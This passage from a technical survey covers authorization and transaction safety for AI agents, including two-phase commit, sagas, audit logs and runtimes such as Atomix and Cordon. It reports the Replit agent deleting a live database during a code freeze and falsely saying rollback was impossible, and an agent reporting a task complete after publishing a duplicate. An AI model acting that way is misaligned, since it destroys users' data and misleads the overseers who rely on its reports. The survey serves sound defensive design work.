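Relying on promises from outside services is a harder problem for a real company. In He and Yu's design, such a promise doesn't expire after a timeout, because the gate may have saved the order just before the connection failed. The service can end the promise only after receiving proof that the order went through or no longer can. If that proof never arrives, an approval or policy could remain frozen indefinitely. Santos-Grueiro's reservations avoid this by expiring, but they delay revocation briefly. The outside service has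 to support whichever method is used.

*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) concerns an earlier stage. It treats current authority and commit-time checks as established ideas and describes how to determine how much authority an agent should have, based on the available evidence and the applicable policy. The result goes to a gate that checks each action. This could help a company decide what an agent may do, but the gate would still have to check whether that decision was current.

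### Proving which version allowed an action

After an incident, an auditor may need to know which rules allowed an action. Open Policy Agent's *Decision Logs* describes a record that includes each bundle's revision at the time of evaluation, the request's input, the result and a timestamp. The engine also returns an identifier for each decision to the calling program, which can store it with the action so that an auditor can match the action to its record.

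In the release example, such a log would correctly show that the old rules allowed the release at 10:00:30, but not which rules were in force when the registry published it at 13:10:07. He and Yu's receipt addresses this by recording both the policy the agent saw and the one that applied when the database saved the change.

| What an auditor needs to know | Open Policy Agent's decision log | He and Yu's receipt |
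|---|---|---|
| Which rules applied? | The bundle revision at the decision | The policy version the agent saw and the version at the write |
| Which facts did the rules use? | The request's input and, in some cases, the results of outside lookups | The recorded values and the evidence from outside services |
| Which permission covered the action? | Only what the input or the bundle contained | The exact permissions used |
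| Did the change happen? | Not recorded | Yes, because the receipt and the change are saved together |

Decision logs can also have gaps. A company can remove sensitive fields, set rules that discard whole entries, or limit the number of entries per second so that the engine drops any excess. One example in the documentation discards the entry for every request that a particular rule allowed. That saves space, but an auditor would need those entries to explain an allowed action. If an entry is too large, the engine also leaves out the results of outside lookups, which may be needed to reproduce the decision.

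A version label can also be misleading. According to AWS, the "Version" field in an IAM policy, with a value such as "2012-10-17", identifies the policy language, not the edition of the policy. Different policies can have the same value, so an audit record needs the identifier of the separate version that IAM creates when a customer edits a managed policy.

Tallam proposes a single tamper-evident record that links each decision to what the enforcing systems then did. This would help when several systems each hold part of the evidence. But even a complete record is of little use if the company has deleted the old rules, because an auditor can't tell from a revision number alone what they required. He and Yu's system keeps old definitions available permanently, while the current policy determines whether the gate may still use them. An auditor can therefore reconstruct a decision from last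 year even if the rules behind it are no longer in force.

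## What do two-phase commit and sagas guarantee, and what do they leave to the gate?

Most of the checks described so far protect a single write in a single service. But an agent that fills an order may have to reserve stock in a warehouse system, charge a card through a payment company and email the customer, and one of these steps can fail after another has succeeded. Database researchers developed two main methods for handling this problem. In two-phase commit, every service gets ready before any acts. In a saga, each service acts in turn, and the system compensates for the earlier steps if a later one fails. Both methods deal with crashes and errors, but neither checks whether the action is still permitted.

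### A vote before anyone commits

*Notes on data base operating systems* (Gray, 1978) gave an early account of two-phase commit, and *The Transaction Concept* (Gray, 1981) compares it to a wedding. The minister asks both partners for their consent and marries them only after both have said "I do". Once a partner has said "I do", that partner can no longer call off the wedding alone.

In a database, a program called the coordinator takes the minister's role, and the services that hold the data are the participants. Mohan, Lindsay and Obermarck describe the steps in *Transaction Management in the R\* Distributed Database Management System* (1986), a paper on an experimental IBM database spread over several sites:

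1. Each participant does its part of the work provisionally. It locks the records involved and keeps a log from which it can undo the work.
2. The coordinator sends every participant a "prepare" message.
3. A participant that can commit saves a prepare record to disk and then votes yes. From then on it can neither commit nor abort by itself. A participant that can't commit votes no, undoes its work and releases its locks at once, because a single no vote stops the whole transaction.
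4. If every vote is yes, the coordinator saves a commit record to disk. This is the commit point for the whole transaction. If a vote is no or doesn't arrive, the coordinator records an abort instead.
5. The coordinator sends out the result. Each participant saves it, acknowledges it and finishes.

A participant must save its prepare record before it votes yes. If it voted first and crashed before saving the record, it would undo its work on restarting, while the other participants might already have committed.

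Gray and Lamport (2004), in *Consensus on Transaction Commit*, state the guarantee as two rules: no participant can commit if another aborts, and no participant can change its outcome later. Gray adds that a database must hide unfinished updates from other transactions, so that nobody acts on an order that then disappears. The rules don't require the participants to finish at the same moment, so one that crashes after voting yes may apply its part hours after the others.

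### Waiting for a crashed coordinator

Two-phase commit can leave a participant stuck after it votes yes but before it learns the result. *Nonblocking Commit Protocols* (Skeen, 1981) gives a three-site example that also applies to an order. Suppose the warehouse has voted yes, and then both the coordinator and the payment service crash. The payment service may have voted no and aborted, or it may have voted yes, received the coordinator's "commit" message and charged the card just before the crash. The warehouse's own records are the same in both cases, so it can't safely commit or abort. It has to wait until one of the others recovers, and meanwhile its locks hold up every other order for the same stock.

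Skeen worked out when a protocol avoids this. For each state a participant can be in, he listed the states that the others might be in at the same time. A protocol never blocks if two conditions hold:

- No state is compatible with both a commit and an abort elsewhere.
- If a participant doesn't yet know that everyone voted yes, nobody else can have committed.

A participant that has voted yes and is waiting breaks both conditions. Skeen's remedy adds a state between waiting and committing, in which a participant has been told that all the votes were yes but hasn't committed yet. If some participants crash, those still waiting can abort because no participant can have committed, and those in the new state can safely commit. The proof assumes that the network never fails and reliably reports which participants have crashed. That assumption may not hold between companies on the internet, where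 a slow service can look the same as a crashed one.

Most repairs of this kind appoint a new coordinator when the old one fails, but Gray and Lamport knew of none with a complete algorithm proven correct. One standard textbook, for example, doesn't explain what a participant should do if two programs both claim to be the coordinator. Gray and Lamport's own protocol, Paxos Commit, replaces the single coordinator with a group of 2F + 1, which can reach a decision as long as F + 1 of them are working. Ordinary two-phase commit is the special case where F is zero. Surviving one failure takes three coordinators, which raises the number of messages from 12 to 17 when there are five participants.

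Mohan and colleagues argued in 1986 that protecting against rare failures didn't justify complicated protocols that slow down normal operation. Gray and Lamport answer that messages within a modern local network take little time compared with writes to disk, and that both protocols wait equally long for the disk. Five extra messages add little to an agent's own delays. Getting the services to take part at all is harder.

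### Why an outside service won't vote

A payment company typically offers an operation such as "charge this card" but no matching "prepare" operation. To join a two-phase commit, the company would have to make the charge provisionally, save a promise to complete it, and keep its records locked until a coordinator in someone else's system sent the result. If that coordinator crashed, the payment company's other customers could be kept waiting. An email service has the further problem that it can't send a message provisionally.

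Helland, who spent a long career building distributed transactions, argues against them in *Life Beyond Distributed Transactions* (2007, later updated). In most such systems, one failed machine stalls the commit. Helland compares this to an airplane that needs all its engines to fly, so each added engine makes it less reliable. To illustrate with invented figures, if five services each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, all five are working about 99.5% of the time. With fifty services, that falls to about 95%. Helland also notes that applications often have to cross trust boundaries and different platforms. Ten years after the first version, he adds, developers still rarely attempted such transactions over more than a few computers.

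Helland's alternative is the tentative operation. The warehouse sets an item aside, and the ordering system later confirms or cancels. This works much like a prepare step, but the warehouse holds back one item instead of locking a database record, and its terms of business can limit how long it does so. The budget reservations discussed earlier work in the same way. However, application developers have to manage the uncertainty themselves instead of leaving it to the database.

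The argument about scale has weakened. Helland concedes that Google's Spanner database provides strongly consistent transactions at extremely large scale with excellent availability, though most developers had no access to anything like it. *Democratizing Scalable Cloud Applications* (Psarakis, 2026) describes Styx, a system that runs transactions across many partitions of data so that the programmer doesn't have to handle their failures. In all the workloads tested, Styx processed at least ten times as many transactions as the best existing systems. A company that keeps its orders, stock and budgets on one such platform can probably have atomic transactions across all of them. But Styx manages only the data inside it, so it doesn't help with the payment company. For agents that use other companies' tools, Helland's stronger argument is the one about the trust boundary.

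### What a saga promises

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, started from transactions that last so long that they delay shorter ones by holding on to database resources. They proposed splitting a long transaction into a sequence of short ones, each of which commits by itself, so that other work can run in between. Each step T has a compensating step C that amends its effect. The database guarantees that one of two things happens:

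T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ if every step succeeds

T₁, …, Tₖ, Cₖ, …, C₁ if the saga fails after step k

A saga runs compensations in reverse order because a later step may depend on an earlier one. If a step fails partway, the database rolls it back, and its compensation never runs.

*ACTA* (Chrysanthis and Ramamritham, 1992) states the model as formal rules and proves that its committed steps can only follow these two patterns. One rule is that if a saga aborts, the compensation for every committed step must itself commit. The proof therefore assumes that compensation eventually succeeds, but a developer can't assume that a refund will go through if the bank has since closed the card. Gray had seen this problem before sagas had a name. In his travel agent example, each booking is a complete transaction for the airline or hotel, and the agent can reverse it only by making another transaction. Gray suggests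 that if nothing else works, the compensating step might just send a person the message "Help, I can't handle this".

A saga can also recover forward. Gray proposed that long transactions declare save points, so that after a restart the system resumes from the latest one instead of discarding the work. A saga can do the same by repeating the failed step and continuing to Tₙ without compensating anything. This suits a temporary fault, such as a mail server that is down for ten minutes, but doesn't help if the bank has declined the card. The steps must also be safe to repeat, which is hard to ensure when a timeout leaves it unclear whether the first attempt worked.

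*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) uses sagas for teams of language-model agents, partly because two-phase commit can leave an agent blocked while the outcome is uncertain.

### One order, failing at each step

Suppose an agent has to reserve a lamp, charge the customer's card £40 and email a confirmation. The middle column assumes that the warehouse and the payment company are both willing to vote on whether to commit. Since nobody can unsend an email, the two-phase version first saves the message in an outbox, which also votes, and a mail program sends it after the commit.

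| What goes wrong | Two-phase commit | Saga |
|---|---|---|
| The lamp is out of stock | The warehouse votes no, and nothing takes effect | The first step fails, and there is nothing to compensate |
| The bank declines the card | The payment company votes no, and the warehouse drops a reservation that nobody else has seen | The warehouse releases a reservation that others may have seen |
| The email fails | If the outbox can't save the message, it votes no and nothing takes effect. If sending fails later, the order stands and the mail program tries again | The system either tries the email again, or refunds the £40 and then releases the lamp |
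| The coordinating program crashes after the card step | The lamp and the charge stay locked until it recovers | The lamp stays reserved and the card stays charged until the program restarts and continues or compensates |

In the last row, the two-phase version has collected every vote but its customer hasn't paid, while the saga's customer has already paid. Neither customer gets a lamp until the program restarts, but the saga meanwhile leaves the warehouse and the payment company free to serve everyone else.

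Compensation repairs some effects much better than others. Releasing the lamp returns the warehouse's stock almost exactly to its earlier state. A refund returns the £40, but the customer has gone without the money in the meantime, and the charge and refund may both appear on the card statement. Once the company has sent an email, it can only send another. Chrysanthis and Ramamritham note that compensation undoes a step semantically but doesn't necessarily restore the database to its earlier state.

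Gray calls an action "real" if nobody can undo it, and gives cash dispensers and airplane wings as examples. He requires the system to postpone such actions until the transaction commits. A saga gets a similar result by putting the irreversible step last. The final step needs no compensation, because once it commits, the whole saga has succeeded. If the email came second in the lamp order and the bank then declined the card, the customer would have a confirmation for an order that no longer existed.

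Only one step can be last, though. If the order also includes handing the lamp to a courier, every step after the handover must be repeatable until it succeeds, because the handover can't be undone. Putting the irreversible step late also helps an authorization gate, since a withdrawal or a new rule that arrives during the earlier steps can still stop that step.

### Acting on a result that later disappears

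Each step of a saga becomes visible as soon as it commits, so other people and programs can act on a result that the saga later reverses. Suppose a warehouse has ten lamps, the saga reserves one, and another order then takes two, leaving seven. If the card payment then fails and the compensation restores the old count of ten, the warehouse will offer two lamps it no longer has. If the compensation instead adds one to the current count, it gets the correct count of eight. Gray observed that in long transactions generally, undoing a change by addition or subtraction leaves other people's changes intact, but it was unclear how many other operations could work this way.

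Even a well-written compensation can't undo decisions that others made in the meantime. A customer who saw "out of stock" may have bought a lamp elsewhere.

A gate can be misled as well. In another invented example, a team has a spending limit of £100 and has spent £95:

1. A saga starts to return some faulty equipment, and its first step credits £20 to the team. The recorded spending falls to £75.
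2. Another agent asks to buy supplies for £20. The gate reads £75, allows the purchase, and the total rises to £95.
3. The supplier rejects the return. The saga's compensation removes the credit, and the total becomes £115.

The gate's mistake was to rely on a credit that could still be undone. A predicate check inside the write would have given the same answer, because the total the gate read was current. A company can avoid the mistake by marking credits from unfinished sagas as pending and leaving them out of the total. O'Neil's reservations follow the same principle. Two-phase commit prevents the problem because the agent can't read the credit until the return is final.

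### Does a "yes" vote promise that permission will last?

A yes vote means that the participant is able to commit. In the system that Mohan and colleagues describe, the record saved before the vote contains the names of the transaction and the coordinator and a list of locks. It doesn't include who approved the transaction. Suppose the lamp order needs a manager's approval, with these invented times:

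| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:00:00 | The warehouse, the payment company and the outbox vote yes. The approval is in force. |
| 10:00:01 | The manager withdraws the approval. |
| 10:00:02 | The coordinator saves the commit record. |
| 10:00:03 | The payment company receives the "commit" message. |

The payment company can't refuse at 10:00:03, even if it checks the approval again, because it gave up that right by voting yes. The warehouse may already have committed, so a refusal could leave the customer with a lamp that nobody had paid for, which the protocol exists to prevent. For a single action, the right place to check is at the enforcing service just before the effect, but here that is too late. The check has to happen by 10:00:02, when the coordinator can still abort.

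If the approval is in the coordinator's own database, the coordinator can check it in the same atomic step that saves the commit record. If another service holds the approval, that service can join the vote. By voting yes, it would promise not to process a withdrawal of the approval until it knows the result, much like the promises from outside services in He and Yu's design. Under Paxos Commit, the approval service would have to vote, because no coordinator can abort a transaction once every participant has registered a yes.

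If the approval service is a participant, blocking can also delay revocation. When the coordinator crashes after the votes, the manager can't withdraw the approval until the coordinator recovers. Santos-Grueiro's expiring reservations avoid an indefinite wait, but they are hard to combine with a yes vote, because a participant that has voted yes can't let its promise lapse without risking a half-finished order. A company therefore has to choose between guaranteeing that all the effects happen together and guaranteeing that a withdrawal takes effect within a fixed time, since it may not be able to do both during a crash.

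### One approval for the plan, or one for each step?

Under two-phase commit, one check at the commit record can cover the whole order. A saga commits each step separately, so the company has to decide what the manager is approving.

| | One approval for the whole plan | A separate approval for each step |
|---|---|---|
| What the manager sees | The combined effect | One effect at a time |
| Age of the approval at the last step | As long as the saga has been running | Usually short |
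| Details that the agent settles later, such as a delivery fee | Outside the approval, unless it sets a range | Visible before the manager decides |
| The manager refuses or is away halfway through | Less likely to matter | The agent has to wait or compensate |

Reviewers tend to check a whole plan more carefully than single steps, as with Claude Code's Plan Mode, but their approval is older by the time the last step runs. A manager who approves only single steps may also allow a combination that nobody would have accepted as a whole.

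A reasonable compromise is to approve the plan once, with the exact effect or a limit for each step, and have each service check at its own commit point that the approval is still in force. The manager could approve again just before the irreversible step, which adds only one prompt, at the point where a mistake would do the most harm. Commit-time authorization could support this if the grant specifies each effect precisely enough for the service to compare it with the request.

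### A withdrawal after the second step

Suppose the manager withdraws approval after the warehouse has reserved the lamp and the payment company has charged the card, but before the email goes out. If the gate only blocks the next action, the customer has been charged £40 and gets no confirmation. The saga's guarantee requires the system to eventually either finish or compensate, but it doesn't specify which to do when approval is withdrawn.

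The right response depends on why the manager withdrew the approval. If the customer cancelled, the system should refund the money and release the lamp. If the manager has only moved to another department, sending the email probably does no harm and saves the customer some worry. If someone has broken into the account that placed the order, even the refund needs checking, since it might send money to the attacker. A record that says only "revoked" doesn't distinguish these cases, so the withdrawal should carry an instruction to finish, undo the completed steps, or freeze everything for a person to examine.

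The company also needs a default for withdrawals that don't specify whether to continue or go back. Going back is safer while every completed step can still be compensated, but the gate must authorize the refund and the release too. If the manager's original approval covered only the three forward steps, a strict gate would refuse the compensation and leave the order half finished. The company can prevent this by including the compensating steps in the plan the manager first approves, as long as withdrawing permission to continue doesn't automatically withdraw permission to compensate.

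## How do agent runtimes hold back or undo partly finished work, and who authorizes the undoing?

Agent runtimes deal with half-finished work in two ways. Some let each action take effect at once and undo it if a later one fails, as a saga does. Others hold effects back until the runtime has checked the whole task. A company with neither depends on the model following its instructions and on having a good backup, as an accident in 2025 showed.

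### A code freeze that nothing enforced

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted the live database of an application that Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, a community for software companies, was building with it. Lemkin had told the agent to observe a code freeze, which meant changing nothing without permission. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. The Register and Fortune reported the case that month, largely from Lemkin's own posts.

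The freeze existed only as text in the conversation. The agent could still write to the live database, so the deletion went through. According to The Register, Lemkin complained that Replit gave users no way to enforce a freeze. With an authorization gate, the runtime or the database would have checked for a freeze before each write and refused the deletion, however the model interpreted its instructions.

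The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin later found that it worked. Amjad Masad, Replit's chief executive, said the company kept backups and could restore a project's entire state with one click. This kind of restore needs only an earlier copy, not an inverse action for each step. But it generally discards whatever people have written since that copy, and it can't recall messages already sent outside the system. Replit also began separating development databases from live ones automatically, so that an agent's unfinished work would no longer touch real data.

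### Undoing finished steps

SagaLLM, the saga system for teams of agents, plans a task before carrying it out as a saga. In Chang and Geng's travel example, a language model drafts an itinerary, the user accepts it, and the system makes five bookings (a flight to Berlin, a hotel, a train to Cologne, a second hotel and a flight home). It pairs each booking with a cancellation, logs each operation's inputs, outputs and stated reasons, and keeps a graph of which bookings depend on which. If the train is full, the system uses the graph to decide what to cancel and in what order. It then replans the affected part and asks the user to confirm the new plan before booking again.

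Chang and Geng tested the design in March 2025 on four problems from REALM-Bench, a set of planning tasks, alongside four language models working alone. In one problem, which involves getting people to a wedding, a traffic accident at 1:00 pm triples the driving time to and from an airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan sent a driver to the airport at 1:00, although the driver had already arrived by 12:40. SagaLLM's log is meant to prevent this, because a plan can't rewrite an action that the log records as done. Chang and Geng say only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but OpenAI's o1 also produced a schedule that got everyone to the wedding on time. They present individual schedules but no overall success rate. The problems are scheduling puzzles, so the tests didn't involve cancelling real bookings.

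Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, object that SagaLLM leaves too much of the recovery to the model. The model writes the code that runs the plan, picks the compensating action for each tool and works out what inputs it needs, and it can get any of these wrong. RAC moves the recovery into ordinary software around the agent:

1. An interceptor writes every tool call and its result to a permanent log.
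2. If a call fails, RAC retries it when the fault looks temporary.
3. If that doesn't help, RAC asks a model for an alternative tool and tries that.
4. If the alternative fails too, RAC rebuilds the order of events from the log and compensates every completed action, later ones first.
5. RAC adds a report of what it did to the agent's context, and the agent carries on from there.

A developer can list the compensating tools in advance, or a tool's maker can name one in the tool's MCP description, for example "cancel_flight" for "book_flight". RAC uses a model to choose the compensation only if both are missing. But Perera and colleagues let a model choose the compensations in most of the tests, so we can learn less about fixed pairs from the results than the criticism of SagaLLM would suggest.

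The most useful tests involve failures that the task description doesn't mention. Perera and colleagues ran each problem three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash and three times with GPT-5.4. The table gives each model's number of successful runs out of three, with Gemini's first.

| What goes wrong | Plain agent | Agent prompted to recover | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines in a job schedule break down temporarily | 0, 0 | 3, 3 | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |
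| The machines break down for good | 0, 3 | 0, 3 | 2, 0 | 3, 3 |
| The last of three flight bookings always fails | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 0 |

RAC did best with the weaker model. With GPT-5.4, an agent with recovery instructions in its prompt did as well as RAC. The scheduling problems are also a poor test of undoing, since Gemini's RAC runs with permanent breakdowns involved no compensation. Only the flight problem forces an agent to cancel finished work, and RAC succeeded in two of six runs on it.

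The two systems differ more clearly in how many tokens (the units of text a model processes) they use. On five REALM-Bench problems whose descriptions did mention the possible failures, SagaLLM used 52,000 to 250,000 tokens and RAC used 9,000 to 33,000. When Perera and colleagues lifted the limits on one problem, SagaLLM went through ten rounds of replanning and 34,000 needless compensations before it stopped without a solution. They had to repair SagaLLM's published code to run it, so its figures are for the repaired version.

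If RAC can't find a compensation for a tool, it also treats that tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues defend this with the example of a print command, which would otherwise raise an error because nothing can "unprint". The same assumption would apply to sending an email or deleting a database, so RAC could report a successful rollback while the worst effect was still in place.

### Keeping effects back

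*Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) begins with the effects that compensation can't repair. An adapter around each tool identifies the resources a call reads or changes and classifies the call's effect.

| Class | Example | When the effect happens | If the task fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | A hotel reservation | When the agent calls the tool | Atomix cancels it |
| Bufferable | A change to a local file | When the task settles | Atomix discards it |
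| Irreversible | An email | When the task settles | Atomix discards it |

Atomix therefore does some undoing as well, but it never lets an email go out early if the adapter has classified it correctly. The agent receives a reply that the email is queued and keeps working. When every call has returned, the orchestrator "seals" the transaction so that nothing more can join it. Atomix then waits until earlier work on the same resources has finished.

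To define "earlier", Atomix gives each transaction T a number e(T), its place in the order. Each resource r has a frontier, which the orchestrator moves up to a number only after every lower-numbered transaction that touches r has finished. If R(T) is the set of resources that T read or might change, T can settle only when

frontier(r) ≥ e(T) for every r in R(T)

Suppose one agent is changing a hotel reservation when a second agent reads it and prepares a confirmation email. Atomix holds the email until the first agent's change has gone through or failed. If the change goes through, the information the second agent read is out of date, so Atomix aborts the second agent's transaction without sending the email.

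Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on 30 retail tasks from τ-bench with GPT-4.1, giving each tool call a 30% chance of a fault. Atomix completed 57% of the tasks without leftovers or duplicates. Checkpoint replay, which restores the agent's saved state and repeats the failed calls, completed 53%, one task fewer than Atomix. Most of the other methods, including saga-style compensation, completed between 0% and 7%.

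The two methods differ much more on emails. Another test ran each method on 500 emails that should not have gone out because the task later failed or became invalid.

| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| No protection | 500 |
| Saga compensation | 400 |
| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Atomix, with the irreversible email put in the wrong class | 300 |
| Atomix | 0 |

Every method also delivered all 500 valid emails. Two other methods sent no invalid ones either, but only after Mohammadi and colleagues wrote special code for the email tool. The saga result is unsurprising, since nobody can unsend an email. The misclassified version matters more in practice, because the protection depends on a developer labeling every tool correctly.

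A third test combined faults, competing agents and irreversible messages. At the lower fault rate, Atomix finished 84% of runs cleanly, against 79% to 82% for the three best alternatives, but the difference is not statistically significant. Mohammadi and colleagues argue for Atomix because those alternatives make agents wait, reject finished work or need more code for each tool. They built every rival method themselves inside one test program.

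Atomix can't release two irreversible effects as a single step. If an email goes out and a bank transfer then keeps failing, Atomix stops and records which of the two happened. Removing this problem would require services that support a commit protocol such as two-phase commit.

### Checking the whole task before release

The fourth system, Cordon, holds back more than Atomix and checks more before release. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent investigating an outage. The agent reads logs that happen to contain a secret key, summarizes them and posts the summary to a Slack channel. A gate that checks one call at a time could reasonably allow all three actions, but together they may publish the key.

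Cordon treats the whole task as one transaction. It applies file changes to a private copy, which the agent can read as if the changes were real, and places messages and other outward actions in an outbox. It also records which results came from which earlier ones, so it can trace the Slack message back to the logs even if the summary no longer contains the key word for word. At the end, it tests the collected work against C, which consists of the user's current intent I, the agent's current authority A and the current policy P, all at time t:

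Cₜ = (Iₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

Cordon commits the transaction T only if T is valid under Cₜ, every outward effect is still in the outbox and Cordon can still undo every local change. Otherwise, it discards the private copy and cancels the messages. In one test, a clean-up command tried to delete many files inside a folder where the agent was allowed to work. The pending deletions exceeded the policy's limit, so Cordon dropped them all. A similar limit might well have stopped the deletion at Replit if the agent could reach the database only through such a runtime.

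The main test had 45 risky tasks and used the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without protection, all 45 harmful effects went through. Existing kinds of defence stopped 14 before they took effect, detected five afterwards and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. The 14 is a combined total for nine kinds of defence, such as prompt filters and sandboxes, each tested on only five of the tasks, whereas a company would normally use several at once. Chen and colleagues also built the tasks around the risks that Cordon's rules address, so the perfect score shows that the rules work as intended but not how well Cordon would handle a risk that nobody had listed.

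Holding changes in a private copy makes undoing local changes quick and complete. In 15 trials with scripted mistakes, Cordon took a median of 4 milliseconds to discard the changes, and the task could resume every time. Git's ordinary restore command left a median of 73 differences, mostly because it ignores untracked files, and no task could resume. On harmless tasks from two standard benchmarks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

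Cordon may fail to notice that someone withdrew an approval while the system was down. If a crash comes after the check but before the commit is complete, Cordon compares the saved files with their targets and, if they still match, finishes the commit. As Chen and colleagues describe it, this step doesn't check authority again.

### Ready for release, but not permitted

Atomix determines when earlier work has settled, while the application judges whether an action is still acceptable. Santos-Grueiro tested how this division affects approvals by having Atomix publish items under five conditions, with two runs of each. In one set-up, the database checked only the request's identity, the resource's version and the path. In the other, CommitGate checked the approval first, and the database checked it again in the same transaction as the publication.

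| Approval at the time of release | Resource checks only | With the authority check |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Published | Published |
| Expired | Published without authority | Refused |
| Revoked before the first check | Published without authority | Refused |
| Revoked after the first check | Published without authority | Refused by the database |
| Revoked, but a second approval is in force | Published | Published |

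With resource checks alone, Atomix made ten publications, six of them unauthorized, and all ten met its conditions for release. With the added check, only the four authorized publications went through. The runs were scripted, so the six-in-ten figure reflects the choice of conditions and doesn't measure how often approvals lapse. The unauthorized publications also aren't a fault in Atomix, which lets developers add their own test before a transaction settles.

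A check there may still come too early. In two of the six refusals, the approval was in force when CommitGate checked it but gone by the time of the write, and only the database could catch this. Cordon requires current authority before it releases anything, but if it sent a message to an outside service that didn't check for itself, the authority could likewise lapse between Cordon's check and the service's action.

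### Does permission to act include permission to undo?

A runtime can discard an unsent email without anyone's permission, but cancelling a hotel room is a new action in someone else's system. The more a runtime relies on undoing actions, the more it matters who may order the undoing. RAC's rollback procedure finds the compensating tool, fills in its inputs and calls it without checking whether the agent is allowed to do so.

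Tallam holds that the original approval of an action is enough to authorize undoing it. In the five-plane architecture, a rule that authorizes an action under some condition "implicitly authorizes the compensation" if the condition later becomes false. The system should therefore attach a compensating instruction to each action it allows. It should also classify actions in advance as fully, partly or not at all compensable, and require explicit authorization for those it can't compensate. A practical advantage is that cleaning up a failed job doesn't have to wait for someone's approval.

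*Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats compensation as a separate operation with its own permissions, dependencies and failures. The recovery planner checks it like any other external action. The target has to be reversible and approved for removal, and nothing that depends on it may exist or be pending. If the cancellation times out, the planner has a second action whose outcome is uncertain and can't mark the first as undone.

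The two positions lead to different answers when an agent loses access halfway through a task. Suppose an agent has booked a flight and a hotel for an employee and is about to rent a car when an administrator revokes its access.

| | The approval covers the reversal | The reversal needs its own permission |
|---|---|---|
| May anyone cancel the flight and hotel? | Yes, because the condition for booking them no longer holds | Only someone whose permission survives the revocation |
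| If nobody with authority is available | The system can cancel both | The company keeps paying for both |
| If an attacker controls the agent | The attacker may be able to cancel real bookings | The attacker can't cancel anything |
| If the employee has already checked in | The permission alone doesn't prevent a cancellation | The check on dependencies can prevent it, if someone has declared the stay |

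Tallam's rule permits the cancellation, but the revoked agent cannot make it. In the same architecture, an agent's authority can never exceed what each person or agent in the chain of delegation held when passing it on, and the system can narrow it further during a task. If the revocation leaves the agent with no authority, another part of the system has to send the cancellations. In Tallam's design, a rollback also restores the chain of delegation to its earlier state. Taken literally, this would give the agent back the access the administrator had just removed, so a developer would have to exempt revocations from the rollback.

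Under the stricter rule, the agent's own request to cancel fails for the same reason as its request for a car. This is safer if the agent has been acting strangely, but it leaves two unwanted bookings. Zhu and colleagues allow a handoff to an authorized operator but don't count the handoff as a completed task.

RAC would handle this case badly because it would treat the refused car rental as a failed call and, after any retry, use a model to find another tool that might do the job. A runtime should never try to work around a withdrawn permission. If no alternative worked, RAC would try to cancel the hotel with the same revoked access. The published procedure ends the rollback at the first failed compensation, so RAC wouldn't attempt to cancel the flight. A gate that refuses an action therefore has to report the missing permission in a form that the runtime can't confuse with a broken tool.

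A company can combine the two rules by granting permission to undo in advance, but to a separate recovery service rather than to the agent. When the hotel confirms the room, the gate would record a second grant that lets the recovery service cancel that one reservation and refund the money only to the card used to pay for it. The grant could expire at check-in. Revoking the agent's access would leave the second grant in force, but an administrator who suspected an attack could withdraw both. The hotel would still check the grant when the cancellation arrived. None of these experiments tested this arrangement, and it requires a service that can accept such narrow permissions.

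Even so, the car may still be booked after the revocation. Zhu and colleagues distinguish services that check authority when they accept a request from those that check when the effect happens. If the agent's request reached a rental company of the first kind just before the revocation, the company may still complete the booking afterwards, and the booking is valid under its own rules. The recovery service could cancel the flight and the hotel and report that the cleanup was complete a minute before the car is charged.

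## What should happen when no one knows whether an action took effect?

The rental car is an example of an ambiguous outcome, in which the caller can't tell whether the effect happened. The usual cause is a timeout, when the runtime stops waiting for an answer. A timeout shows only that no answer came in time, and any of three things may have happened:

- The request never reached the service, so nothing changed.
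- The service carried out the request, but its answer got lost.
- The request is still on its way or in a queue, and the service will carry it out later.

A server error can leave the outcome just as unclear. *Advanced error handling*, a guide from the payment company Stripe, advises programmers to treat the outcome of any request that returns error 500 as unknown, because the operation may have taken effect anyway.

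### One invoice, created twice

Suppose an agent has to bill a customer £600 through an outside invoicing service. The details are invented.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The agent asks the service to create the invoice. |
| 14:00:30 | No answer has come, and the runtime reports a timeout. |
| 14:00:40 | The agent lists the customer's invoices and finds none. |
| 14:00:45 | The agent sends the request again, and the service creates an invoice at once. |
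| 14:01:30 | The first request leaves a queue, and the service creates a second invoice. |

The list was accurate at 14:00:40. It ruled out an invoice that already existed, but not one still to come.

*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) records the same sequence with a real model and a simulated LinkedIn. Claude Opus 5.5 tried to publish an announcement, got a timeout, listed the recent posts and published again. The first post then appeared, 90 seconds after the agent sent it. The agent reported the task as completed.

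Li also proves that checking alone can't solve this problem. Take an agent that decides only from what it can observe, and that would finish the job within a time T if the first request had been lost. Let λ be the delay before a query shows a new effect, and δ the time between the timeout and the moment the service carries out the first request. If the service has no protection against repeats and

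δ > T + λ

then the agent is certain to create a duplicate. Until it retries, everything it sees is the same as if the request had been lost. The agent could avoid this if the service guaranteed to carry out any request within a time Δ, because it could wait Δ + λ and then check. Li notes that few services publish such a limit.

### How an idempotency key works

The standard remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that lets a service recognize a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice. If both invoice requests had carried the same key, the service would have created only one invoice, whichever request it handled first.

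Stripe's *Idempotent requests* describes how this works in version 1 of its API. Once Stripe begins to execute a request, it saves the resulting status code and response body under the request's idempotency key. A retry with the same key gets that saved response. Stripe also compares the details of the two requests and returns an error if they differ, so an agent can't accidentally reuse a key for a different amount.

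Stripe also saves 500 errors and returns the same error on every retry. This protects the customer from a second charge, but the customer still doesn't know whether the first one went through. Li proves that resending a request with the same key until a response confirms the action produces exactly one effect, but if Stripe has saved an error, that confirmation may never come. In version 2 of its API, Stripe instead tries to complete failed work when a retry arrives.

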